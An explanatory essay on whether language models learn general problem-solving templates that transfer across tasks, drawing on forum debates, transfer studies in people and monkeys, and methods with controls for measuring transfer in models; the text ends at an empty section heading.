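# Do language models learn general templates that transfer across tasks, and what would count as evidence?

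## What is the claim that language models work from templates?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to write software, solve mathematics problems and summarise contracts, although no programmer wrote separate instructions for each task. Researchers disagree about how models came to handle such varied tasks. Some think a model only accumulates solution patterns that each suit one kind of task, while others think it also learns patterns general enough to work for many kinds.

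A template is, roughly, a reusable pattern for solving problems, with open slots for the details of each one. In school algebra, for example, "distance equals speed multiplied by time" stays the same while the trains and stations change. A specific template, such as a routine for train questions, works for one kind of task and its close variants, while a general template works across tasks that differ in subject, wording and format. One general template is to assume an answer, work out its consequences and reject it if they clash, which works for a logic puzzle, a faulty program and a medical diagnosis.

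In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis (2025) wrote in *A Bear Case*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, that newer models "just have bigger sets of templates now". When a commenter asked about the phrase, Ruthenis explained that a language model matches a problem to the closest item in a growing database of template problems and fills in the details, while people build a new model of the problem. A one-sentence reply disagreed, giving the commenter's intuition that models also learn to implement more general templates.

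### How developers build and test a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

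Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i, then over a text of N tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten candidates at every step has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Perplexity doesn't measure how a model makes its predictions, so two models could have the same perplexity even if one memorised many facts and phrases and the other learned the process that produced the text.

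Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Much of this work concerns the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. A longer chain of thought uses more computation on a problem without changing the weights.

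A model can also learn a task from its prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) give an example in which the prompt contains "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and the model answers 12. It has to treat the plus sign as "add the two numbers and then one more", a rule that the prompt never states.

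A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but its activations, the numbers each layer computes from the text, change with the input. Attention carries information between positions in the text. For each token, the network scores that token and the ones before it, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes in information from those positions in those proportions. In the altered sums, attention lets the first two examples influence the answer to the third. If a model holds a template, its fixed pattern is presumably in the weights, and the details that fill the slots are in the activations.

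Finally, pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. High pass@k with low pass@1 means that the model can produce correct solutions but rarely does. One commenter on *A Bear Case* uses this point, arguing that even Pythia-70M, a tiny model by modern standards, starts to do well on a set of competition mathematics problems when it has 10,000 attempts at each. Further training may then work by elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already had. The commenter expected hard, checkable questions to extend a model's latent ability a long way.

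### The argument for a growing database

Ruthenis thinks the unevenness in what models can do is finer than strength in some domains and weakness in others. A model can do task A and fail at a very similar task B, even though any person who can do A can do B. He infers that a model's competence seems to consist of separate points in the space of problems, together with the immediate neighbourhood of each. He takes the points to be the problems whose solutions appear in the training data. He credits the metaphor to Cole Wyeth, another LessWrong writer. On this account, models seem to generalise further than they do because observers have a poor idea of what the training data contains. He grants that models generalise somewhat, but thinks they do so far less than most people suppose.

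The comment about template problems describes a mechanism that Ruthenis calls "top-down", in which the model starts with a stored pattern and fits it to the case. On this account, models improve by storing more patterns, finding closer matches and filling in more detail, which would raise scores on questions that come without worked examples. A long chain of thought also helps, because it gives the model time to work out the structure of the problem and find a more detailed fit.

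Ruthenis argues that people may also start from a stored template, but can build an entirely new abstract model of the problem and refine it until it matches almost perfectly. He credits this ability for people's reliability, their capacity to stay on track during long work, and their genuinely new ideas. The difference between people and models should show most in tasks with what he calls long inferential distances, where the work has moved so far from its starting point that describing it in terms of the original templates becomes very complicated. He cites software agents that break down once a codebase is complex enough, and game-playing agents that get stuck in loops.

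The same comment illustrates the contrast with two ways to colour the area inside a curve. One is to fill it in with a pencil, and the other is to make a collage from ready-made paper shapes. With a rich enough collection of shapes, the collage can match the curve as closely as anyone likes, but complicated curves require far larger collections, whereas a pencil can fill in any curve from the start.

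Ruthenis's main concession, also part of the analogy, is that the two methods converge, so a model with a sufficiently expressive database would be as reliable as a human. He objects that the database method is ruinously inefficient, and he suggested that it might saturate at about the level of GPT-4, which later models have passed. His argument depends heavily on what sort of template the database holds. Suppose that the problems in some field vary in ten independent ways with four possibilities each, which makes 4¹⁰ combinations, or a little over a million. A model that needs a separate template for every combination needs over a million templates. A model with one reusable part for each possibility needs only forty parts and a reliable way of joining them, which is closer to the pencil than to the collage. Ruthenis could answer that models fail to join the parts correctly over a long piece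 of work.

Uneven competence is weaker evidence than Ruthenis suggests. A model with a separate pattern for each task would be uneven, but so would a model with one general procedure that only some wordings trigger. The appeal to unknown training data can be used to explain away almost any success, since few outsiders can check what a commercial model was trained on. *A Bear Case* also argues from the effort that developers spend on eliciting abilities from models. If models contained a seed of real generality, Ruthenis writes, even the crudest agent programs of early 2023, which ran a model in a loop, would have brought it out. This assumes that a general ability is easy to elicit. One commenter disputed that, suggesting that benchmarks may understate what models can do because of poor elicitation or poor supporting software. Ruthenis said that he was not fully committed to his view.

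### Many specific templates

The database view has a longer history. In 2023 François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC puzzle tests, described a language model as a store of small programs learned from human writing. In his account, a prompt works like a search query, where one part picks out a program and the rest supplies its input. He also allowed for blends between stored programs, so the store he described was more than a look-up table.

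More recently, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel bases an argument on the fact that AI companies train their models in particular workplace skills, such as making PowerPoint slides as a consultant would. He argues that if the companies expected models to generalise well, they could automate a top AI researcher without teaching slide-making, and the automated researchers could then work out the rest. He concludes that the companies expect models to keep generalising poorly and learning poorly on the job. Patel himself raises the objection that even if a model could learn such skills at work, training it once might be cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. A company would probably choose the cheaper option whichever view of templates is correct, so its training choices are only indirect evidence.

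### General templates as well

The LessWrong writer Numendil gave an early statement of the general view in *Transformer language models are doing something more general* (2022). It drew on three papers about transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. The papers broadly found that transformers trained on ordinary language generalise better than expected, with little or no further training, even to tasks with no obvious connection to language. One example is offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. Numendil reasoned that pretraining on text could help there only if it taught the network something general enough to apply to both. He guessed that well-trained transformers end up in the same small region of possible weight settings whatever their task, and that most of training goes towards reaching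 that region and relatively little towards learning the task itself.

He marked all this as speculative, and it only partly supports the idea that models learn general templates. A solution pattern might carry over from text to game records, but so might something more elementary, such as a well-scaled starting point for the weights or a tendency to copy earlier items in a sequence. Numendil suspected that what carries over is the attention mechanisms that some researchers had already linked to in-context learning. Gradient descent learns slowly, from billions of examples, whereas a trained model can pick up a seemingly new task from about five examples in a prompt. A commenter named Hastings asked whether this fast learning works only for tasks that the training data already represents.

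Models may also learn templates because a compact general formula helps them do better on their training text than a "switchboard" of presets for individual cases. *Paper club: He et al. on modular arithmetic (part I)*, a LessWrong post on arithmetic in small networks, lists this as one possibility. The same issue came up in the discussion of *A Bear Case*, where one participant argued that a model with low enough perplexity on his writing must run many of the important algorithms that run in him, because his reflection and self-correction cause what he writes. Another replied that this depends heavily on how low the perplexity is. Memorising more facts is an easier way to lower it, and training may run out of data and computing power long before it forces a model to acquire the deeper algorithms. Both accept that a perfect predictor would need those algorithms, but they disagree about which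 kind of learning is easier before that point, which experiments can examine.

Training after the base-model stage might change the balance. A commenter in the same thread expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to teach models a widening range of tasks and, beyond that, general strategies for generating hypotheses and making decisions. This is probably the most practical form of the general view, because it predicts that training on mathematics or code will improve performance on other tasks.

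The position of Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues is harder to classify, and they present it as a middle one. They reject both the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from Emily Bender and colleagues for systems that string together likely words, and the claim that large models have developed advanced humanlike reasoning. They argue that a model extrapolates from what it learned in training, and that the context directs it to the relevant part. Examples in the prompt provide this direction for a base model, and after instruction training an ordinary request can provide it too. If the task closely resembles the training data, the model can rely on memory. It produces fluent falsehoods when the relevant data is missing or the prompt fails to call it up.

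Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use the altered sums as their main argument against the view that language models are parrots. They argue that the most likely token after "8 + 3 =" is 11, so a model that answers 12 must be doing more than choosing the most likely token. This works only against the view that a model ignores the rest of the prompt. After two examples of the altered rule, 12 may well be the most likely continuation, and the interesting question is how the model computes that. They also leave open how broad the absorbed material is. A model could extrapolate from a narrow pattern for sums or from a broad pattern for inferring rules, so their account is compatible with both specific and general templates.

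### New problem models built during the attempt

The remaining possibility, which Ruthenis attributes only to people, is that a solver builds a representation of the particular problem, with its own parts and rules, and revises it when it doesn't fit. The solver may start from a template, as long as it can depart from it when the problem requires.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues make a similar distinction, using a standard classification of educational goals that ranks "understand" below "apply". A student who can explain what a verb is and give examples understands the idea. A linguist working out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language has to apply it, because nobody has already classified the words. They argue that language models reach the first level but not the second. Much of their evidence of failure on simple tasks comes from GPT-4 and the even older Flan-T5, so it can't establish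 what current systems do. Others hold the opposite view, including the Microsoft researchers who in 2023 saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

One explanation for a human advantage is that people keep learning while they work. A commenter on *A Bear Case* attributes many of the odd weaknesses of language models to their frozen weights, since a person several hours into a problem has changed in ways that a model has not. The chain of thought complicates this explanation, because a model can write down a provisional description of a problem, find a contradiction and write a better one, which every later step can use through attention. Ruthenis would regard that as a longer search for a closer template. Another commenter objected that he overlooks how much extra computation at answer time strengthens reasoning across domains. The written steps may not show which view is right, because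 a model that tries one stored pattern after another can produce much the same text as one that revises a single new pattern.

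## How can a template be defined so that it can be tested?

It is more useful to define a template by whether the same way of solving a problem still works when the problem changes than by how a solution reads. Two solvers can write the same solution for different reasons, so the text of a solution can't separate the two views.

### Changing the numbers, the story and the structure

Suppose a solver has learned from travel problems, such as finding how far a car goes in 3 hours at 60 kilometres an hour (180 kilometres). The mildest change is to the numbers, such as asking how far the car goes in 4 hours at 80 kilometres an hour (320 kilometres). A solver that multiplies speed by time will get this right, but one that only remembers that 60 and 3 go with 180 won't.

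The story can change too. A pump that delivers 15 litres a minute puts 300 litres into a tank in 20 minutes. The setting is no longer a road and the units are different, but the answer is still a rate multiplied by a time. The same relation holds for a painter who finishes a third of a room each hour and needs 3 hours for the whole room, although here the time is the unknown.

Changing a problem's structure changes how its quantities are related. If the tank also leaks 5 litres a minute, the solver has to subtract one rate from the other, and 300 litres takes 30 minutes. If a second painter who needs 6 hours alone joins the first, their rates add up to 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of a room an hour, and the job takes 2 hours. Averaging the two times gives 4.5 hours, which must be wrong because the faster painter needs only 3 hours alone. If the leak speeds up as the tank fills, the tank no longer fills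 at a constant rate, and a good solver stops using the simple formula.

*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) distinguishes a change of story from a change of structure. A difference between two problems is structural if it affects whether the solution works, and a surface difference otherwise. For example, painting the tank blue is a surface change, while making a hole in it is a structural one.

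The generality of a template is then the range of changes under which it still works. It works after a surface change if the same procedure still gives the right answer, and after a structural change if the procedure still serves as one part of a longer solution, as it does for the leaking tank. A solver that keeps multiplying by a constant when the rate varies has applied its template too widely, and a test should count that as a failure. Templates can also be general in different ways. One might work for every story told in English sentences but fail when the same facts come in a table, while another might handle both sentences and tables but only for travel problems.

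### Fixed text and variable text

*Parrot Mind* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) formally describes templates in the solutions that language models write. It divides a solution's words into template, which stays nearly the same for every problem of one kind, and content, which varies. One example is an old Chinese puzzle that gives the number of heads and legs among some chickens and rabbits and asks how many of each animal there are. The solution names two unknowns, sets up two equations and solves them. After "we have two", the next word is "equations", whatever the animals and numbers are.

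In their definition, each template word depends only on the template words before it, while a content word depends on both the template and the problem. The template leaves a labelled gap, such as "x = number of", and the model fills it by finding the matching item in the question and copying it.

Fixed templates would reduce how much a model has to learn. A vocabulary of 10⁴ tokens allows 10²⁰ possible sequences of five tokens, far more than the roughly 10¹¹ weights of GPT-3 or the similar number of tokens in its training text. Without some structure in the text, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with length. If each kind of task has one fixed template, the number grows only in proportion to the number of kinds of task multiplied by the length of a solution.

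Yang and colleagues then let templates nest, so that the content of a large template can be a smaller template with its own gaps. They argue that the amount to learn then grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. For example, forty reusable parts could replace 4¹⁰ separate templates, and forty is 4 times the base-4 logarithm of 4¹⁰, which is 10. The saving is this large only if tasks split into parts that don't affect one another.

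They need nesting because a flat template can be, in their words, "too specific". One question asks for Melanie's current age, given that she will be 18 in ten years. Her name and the numbers can vary, but "current age" and "in ... years" can't, because those phrases determine which operation the equation uses. So they belong to the template, which then works only for questions about current ages. With nesting, an upper template (find the target, collect the facts, write an equation, report the result) can work for many arithmetic problems, and a lower one turns "will be 18 years old in ten years" into "age + 10 = 18".

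Their formal results show that transformers with this structure exist, but not whether training produces one. To look for the structure in real models, Yang and colleagues took a written solution to a toy task, joining the last letters of several words, and swapped in different words and letters. They measured how much each model's next-token probabilities varied at every position. The gap in variation between content and template positions rose from 0.15 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.82 in the largest Llama 2 model, where 1 is ideal, and accuracy on the task rose from zero to 28%. Larger models do better at most things, so this correlation is weak evidence that the separation causes the accuracy. One 30-billion-weight model separated the two kinds of position perfectly and still scored zero, so predicting the fixed words isn't enough to solve the task. In a more direct test, the researchers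 trained a small Llama 2 model on the chicken-and-rabbit puzzle while varying the content, and it did better than when trained with random synonyms or no replacement.

The main limit of this account for studying general templates is that it ties templates to words. "Distance equals speed times time" and "litres equal litres per minute times minutes" share few words, so under this account they are two templates, although they express the same relation. A definition that covers general templates has to refer to what the solver computes.

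### Transfer in people and monkeys

Psychologists have argued over the same issue for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, told them the true area after each guess, and then tested them on other shapes. Most improved less on the new shapes than on similar rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share identical elements. One person's errors were twice as large for 41 square centimetres as for 42, though from only about ten guesses at each size. This resembles the isolated points of competence that Ruthenis sees in language models, so unevenness alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

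Whether Thorndike and Woodworth's theory supports only specific templates depends on what counts as an element. They allowed an element to be an idea, such as a habit of correcting for one's usual underestimates. If an element can be that abstract, the rate relation is one too, and the theory permits wide transfer.

In Harry Harlow's experiments, published in 1949, monkeys seemed to learn something more general. He showed a monkey two objects, one with food under it, and let it choose several times before replacing both with a new pair. The monkey can only guess on the first trial of each pair, so the usual measure is the second trial (Thomas, 2019, *Learning to Learn*). A monkey that has learned to stay with an object that had food under it, and to switch from one that didn't, will choose correctly on that trial with any pair.

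Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 problems. On the second trial of each problem, they averaged 52% correct over the first eight problems and over 90% over the last 112 (Medin, 1972, *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*). Harlow called the result a learning set and credited the monkeys with "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem". The objects kept changing, so a habit of choosing a particular object could hardly explain the improvement. Medin also describes a later experiment in which variety in training mattered. Monkeys trained only on new pairs did better on a further set than monkeys trained mostly on repeated ones.

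The closest human counterpart to a general template is a schema, an abstract description of a type of problem and its solution. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, studied how people form schemas. Participants read two stories and described how they were similar. One story was about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. For some participants, the other was about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw water from all sides. Participants then tried to solve a medical problem in which a doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at full strength the rays would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The matching solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

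About 10% of people find this solution without any story, about 30% after one story, and about 75% when given a hint to use the story, according to Holyoak and Koh's summary of the early experiments. Many people had therefore learned something they could use but didn't notice that it applied. Gick and Holyoak found that two matching stories produced significantly more transfer than one, both before and after a hint. People who wrote better descriptions of what the stories had in common were also more likely to solve the medical problem.

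Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, repeated the experiment with a control for having read two stories. Before any hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the medical problem, compared with 16% of those who read the same two stories without comparing them. After everyone received a hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, so comparison seems to have helped people notice the connection more than it helped them use it. There were only 19 people in each group.

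This success was fragile. When Catrambone and Holyoak put half an hour of unrelated questionnaires between the stories and the problem, only about 10% of people solved it unprompted, whether or not they had compared the stories. After a week, about 7% did. People did transfer the solution after a week when they had read three stories, answered detailed questions about the relevant features, and then met a slightly reworded problem that stressed what it shared with the stories. Holyoak and Koh, by contrast, tested transfer from the ray problem to a problem about mending a light bulb with lasers, which are much more like rays than soldiers are. Among students who had met the ray problem in a textbook several days earlier, 81% solved the light bulb problem, against 10% of a control group.

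Given results like these, it is hard to say whether people transfer well or badly without specifying how far the new task is from the old one. In 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed describing that distance along several dimensions. Some concern what carries over, such as whether it is a fixed routine or a broad principle, and how much the person has to remember and recognise unaided. Others concern the context: the field of knowledge, the physical and social setting, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task and its medium, such as speech or writing. Field, purpose and medium have clear equivalents for a language model, but some of the other dimensions do not. A hint in the prompt also removes the model's need to recognise which template applies, as a hint did for Gick and Holyoak's participants.

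### Why a general rule can be cheaper

Description length gives a reason to expect general templates in any system that learns from enough varied examples. It is the number of bits needed to write something down, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 situations involving a rate and that a separate solution for each takes 200 bits. All 50 solutions then take 50 × 200 = 10,000 bits. One general rule of 200 bits, plus a 20-bit slot map for each situation that records which quantity is the rate and which is the time, takes 200 + 50 × 20 = 1,200 bits.

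Separate rules for n situations take 200n bits, while a general rule takes 200 + 20n, so the general rule is shorter once there are two situations. But a general rule may well take more bits to state than a specific one. If it took 2,000 bits, plus the same 20 per situation, it would be shorter only with twelve or more situations. If description length were all that mattered, a learner would hold general rules for families of tasks that come up in many forms and specific rules for the rest, so evidence for one kind of rule wouldn't exclude the other.

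The argument also depends on the slot maps being short. If each one took 190 bits, the total would be 9,700 bits and the saving would almost disappear. The fortress experiments suggest that the hard part for people can be seeing that soldiers correspond to rays.

A network also may not learn the short description, because gradient descent improves predictions without penalizing the model for each bit it stores. A model with room for 10,000 bits might keep the 50 separate solutions, especially if it saw each situation many times in training. Limited capacity or the need to handle a fifty-first situation may push it towards the shorter solution, but experiments are needed to find out whether either does.

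### Redescription, look-up tables and the choice of unit

Almost any behaviour fits some template if the template is vague enough. "Read the question, choose a suitable method and apply it" describes every successful solution, but it doesn't help predict which problems a solver will get right. Anyone who claims that a solver uses a template therefore has to say beforehand which problems it will get right and wrong. Someone who thinks a model has only a template for travel problems should expect it to fail on problems about tanks, and can't widen the template if the model succeeds. If they think the model has a general rate template, they can't explain a failure by saying that the wording didn't trigger it, unless they can name a hint that does trigger it.

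Harlow's monkeys improved from one problem to the next, and at least two accounts fit that rising curve. Medin argued that the improvement needn't involve complex abstraction, and that feedback from expected rewards spreads between problems through ordinary generalisation between stimuli. Because the curve fits both his account and Harlow's, he turned to other evidence, including memory. Harlow had doubted that his monkeys would do much better than chance on the first trial of an old problem, but young monkeys in a later experiment beat chance on 90 problems that were repeated after a month. Medin thought that theories based on strategies such as "keep what won" were at best incomplete about this kind of memory. The result doesn't rule out Harlow's view, since a monkey could remember old pairs and also have a general rule, but memory gave a way to compare the two accounts that the rising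 curve did not.

A large enough look-up table can match a general rule on every case that anyone tests. For example, a table of 10,000 entries can hold every product of two whole numbers from 1 to 100. Testing on random cases from a much larger set makes such a match much less likely. There are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and a table that covered half of them would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 random products right. Experimenters have similar control with artificial tasks that follow a formal template, because they can hold back whole families of cases from training.

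This reply works best when the full set of cases is known, but nobody can list all possible faulty programs or draw a fair sample of them. Real models can also blend stored patterns, as Chollet's account allows, so a dense collection of patterns might behave like a rule over a wide range of problems. In such cases, experimenters can look inside the solver for a difference between a rule and stored patterns. If one component handles rates for cars, pumps and painters, disabling it should harm performance on all three kinds of problem, whereas deleting one entry from a table affects only the problem that entry answers.

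It is also unclear how large a template is. Yang and colleagues start from words, but the unit could be a single step, such as adding two rates, or a whole strategy, such as exhaustive search. The choice can affect whether two tasks count as sharing a template. Filling a leaking tank and sharing a paint job have little in common as whole tasks, but both include a step that combines two rates.

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, compared two sizes of unit in agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. The agents wrote down reusable skills, as text notes or short programs, and could retrieve them in later tasks. In one arrangement, an agent wrote one skill after each whole task. In the other, it split the task into subtasks and wrote one skill after each subtask. The researchers ran 11 models on three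 sets of tasks, covering everyday apps, office documents and data analysis, and compared each agent with the same agent without stored skills.

| Skill written for | Change with text notes | Change with programs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | −1.2 points | −4.1 points |
| Subtask | +1.9 points | +0.5 points |

The average changes in success rate are small, but individual results vary a lot. On the app tasks, for instance, whole-task text notes lowered the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 68% to 58% but raised that of a large Qwen3 model from 7% to 18%. The two kinds of agent also differed in that only one planned subtasks. To check whether this mattered, Feng and colleagues gave subtask skills to the agent that worked on whole tasks. These skills helped it more than its own did on all three sets.

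The researchers explain the pattern with two measures. Specificity is high when a skill's description closely resembles at least one real task, and abstractness is high when its resemblance is spread evenly over many tasks. Success first rose and then fell as either measure increased. A score that multiplies the two predicted success better. Success was higher on the tasks whose retrieved skills scored highest than on those whose skills scored lowest, at 24.5% versus 14% for the whole-task agent and 31% versus 23% for the subtask agent. When the researchers split the stored skills at the median score and reran the agents, the agents also succeeded more often with the higher-scoring half.

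This is evidence that units smaller than a whole task can be better for reuse, at least when a model writes them down. It doesn't show what units the weights hold. The score also relies on text similarity, so a skill can count as abstract because its topic is common, even if it captures no shared structure in Holyoak and Koh's sense.

### A working definition

For testing, a template can be defined as a part of a solver's procedure that does the same job when the content changes, works on more than one problem, combines with other parts, and helps cause the answer. It can be any size, but anyone who claims to have found one has to state its size before testing.

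Invariance to content means the part treats 60 kilometres an hour and 15 litres a minute the same way once they are in the slot for the rate. The final answers should still differ, because the inputs do. Reuse means the solver has one such part for both problems, rather than two copies that happen to agree. If training improves the part on travel problems, the solver should also get better at tank problems.

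Combination means that the part still works when used with others, for example when the solver first subtracts a leak and then finds the time. A model could do this through factored representations, which keep independent features of a task approximately separate. A causal role means that changing or disabling the part changes the answers that depend on it and leaves unrelated answers mostly unchanged. This condition rules out patterns that a researcher sees in the written solution or the activations but that have no effect on the answer.

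Each of these criteria is a matter of degree, and a specific template can meet all four within its own kind of task. A part that works for cars and trains, and combines well with other steps in travel problems, is still specific to travel. If it also handles pumps, painters and a table of hourly wages, it is general across at least those subjects and formats.

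## What would count as evidence for general templates?

Researchers can look for a template that serves two tasks by training a model on one of them, A, and measuring how its score changes on the other, B:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B without that training).

Transfer can be negative, since training on A may damage something that B needs.

### Measuring transfer

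Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on task B before any further training and 52 after training on task A. The transfer is 12 points. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a study of transfer between tasks and between languages, reports such differences in percentage points.

Twelve points could be a large gain or a small one, depending on how much the model can improve at B. It helps to train a second copy of the model on B itself, with the same amount of data. If this copy scores 60, direct training is worth 20 points, and the ratio of the two gains is

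(52 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.6.

Training on A therefore gave 60% of the benefit of training on B. But some of that benefit may have nothing to do with how A's problems are solved. To find out, researchers can train another copy on a version of A that keeps the same words and layout but shuffles the answers among the problems, so that no method leads from a problem to its answer. If this copy scores 49, the structure of A accounts for only 52 − 49 = 3 points, and the ratio falls to 3/20 = 0.15. On a test of 500 questions, sampling error can easily produce a difference of 3 points, so the experiment would also need a longer test or several training runs.

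Ratios are unreliable when the denominator is small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the average relative gain of mathematics-trained models on other tasks by their relative gain on mathematics. For other kinds of reasoning, two versions of one model got 741.5% and 79.6% on this index. The first version's index was so high because it had improved little at mathematics, and it scored lower than the second on three of the four reasoning tests.

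A model that scores 90 also has less room to improve than one that scores 40. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the gain by the gap between the starting score and the best achievable score. If the best achievable score is 95, a rise from 90 to 93 closes 60% of the gap, while a rise from 40 to 50 closes 18%. This helps compare gains on easy and hard tasks, but the scrambled control is still needed.

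Researchers can also count how many examples of B the training on A saves. If a model needs 1,000 examples of B to reach a score of 60, but only 400 after training on A, then A has saved 600 examples. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this saving for models that trained on English text and then on Python code. They calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well without the English. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the English was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the model actually had. When Python was scarce, the saving closely followed the formula

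D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38,

where D_T is the saving in characters, D_F is the amount of Python in the second stage, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. Ten times as much Python increases the saving by only about half, because 10^0.18 is about 1.5, so the benefit of the English shrinks relative to the Python. When Python was plentiful, pretraining on English actually made the smallest models worse. The saving also combines everything that English and Python have in common, from the words in comments and variable names to any shared procedures.

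*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a term for the limits of such pretraining. It models the prediction error on the second task as

(A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of data from the second task, E is the error that no model could remove, and A, α and β are constants. The term G, called the transfer gap, is what would remain inside the brackets even after unlimited pretraining.

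These measures can give different results. Training on A might raise a model's first score on B without raising its final score, or help it learn B faster without raising its first score. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list five measures and recommend using several. They note, for example, that the time a learner takes to reach a target score depends on the target, which may be arbitrary.

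### Rival explanations and their controls

The model may have seen B already. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's exact-completion rate fell to zero.

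The control is to test models on problems that did not exist when the training data was collected. Wu and colleagues used a program to generate long arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, and in some runs they gave rewards at random instead of for correct answers. Random rewards clearly raised its accuracy on MATH-500, but on the generated arithmetic only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement.

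A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so these runs serve as a control. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that in an earlier experiment random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Without the control, researchers might have credited all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers. The review treats the cause as unsettled. Possible explanations include memorised problems, a side effect of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing tendencies, and the model's strength at the start.

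Tasks A and B may also share a format. If a model learns from A to put its final answer where the marking program checks, it will score higher on B without solving B any better. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gives a possible example from a test set with no leaked problems. The small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that training changed the layout of the answers.

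*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B practised mathematics problems and was rewarded only for correct layout. Its average on three mathematics tests rose from 36.6 to 51.6, compared with 53.0 when it was rewarded for correct answers. On one science test and three coding tests, its average rose from 36.2 to 42.7 with rewards for layout, but only to 37.8 with rewards for correct answers. The apparent transfer from mathematics to code and science therefore didn't depend on telling the model which answers were right. But the model was still writing solutions to mathematics problems, so the mathematics itself may have contributed. Rewards for layout produced about 91% of the mathematics gain from correct-answer rewards for Qwen, but only about 44% for a Mistral model.

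Researchers can control for format by testing B in a layout not used in A, or by first finding the layout in which the untrained model does best. When Wu and colleagues removed the chat layout from their prompts, the untrained Qwen model did much better, and most of the apparent gain from training disappeared.

Transfer could also come from elicitation, in which training helps a model use abilities it already has. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, and each of the four raised its MATH-500 score by about 20 points. But its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on those two subjects. Since any of the four subjects improved its mathematics, the model may already have had the mathematical ability and needed only some practice at reasoning to use it. All four subjects might also have taught the same general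 template, so these results alone can't distinguish elicitation from learning a template.

To control for elicitation, researchers can get the best possible performance from the model before training it on A, using clear instructions, worked examples in the prompt and many attempts at each problem. Researchers disagree about how to interpret success over many attempts. If the model can reach 52 on B with these methods, training on A probably taught it nothing that B required. The model might still have learned a general template earlier, but this experiment wouldn't show that.

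Further training can also improve a model's performance across tasks in general, for example by improving how it processes instructions. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), training on text classification improved performance on school mathematics problems by more than simple similarity between the datasets would predict. Training on the scrambled version of A controls for this general improvement, as does the same amount of training on an unrelated task. Scrambling has to preserve the length, vocabulary and layout, because changing them too could make the structure of A look more important than it is.

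Finally, researchers may have selected test tasks that showed transfer. *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning* (2023) measured transfer between 1,757 pairs of language tasks and found that training on the first task often had no marked effect on the second, although a substantial minority of pairs showed clear gains or losses. Reporting only the best pairs could make transfer look common. Even if no transfer exists, a researcher who tries 20 independent test tasks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the test tasks before training and reporting every result.

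### Answers, transfer and internal states

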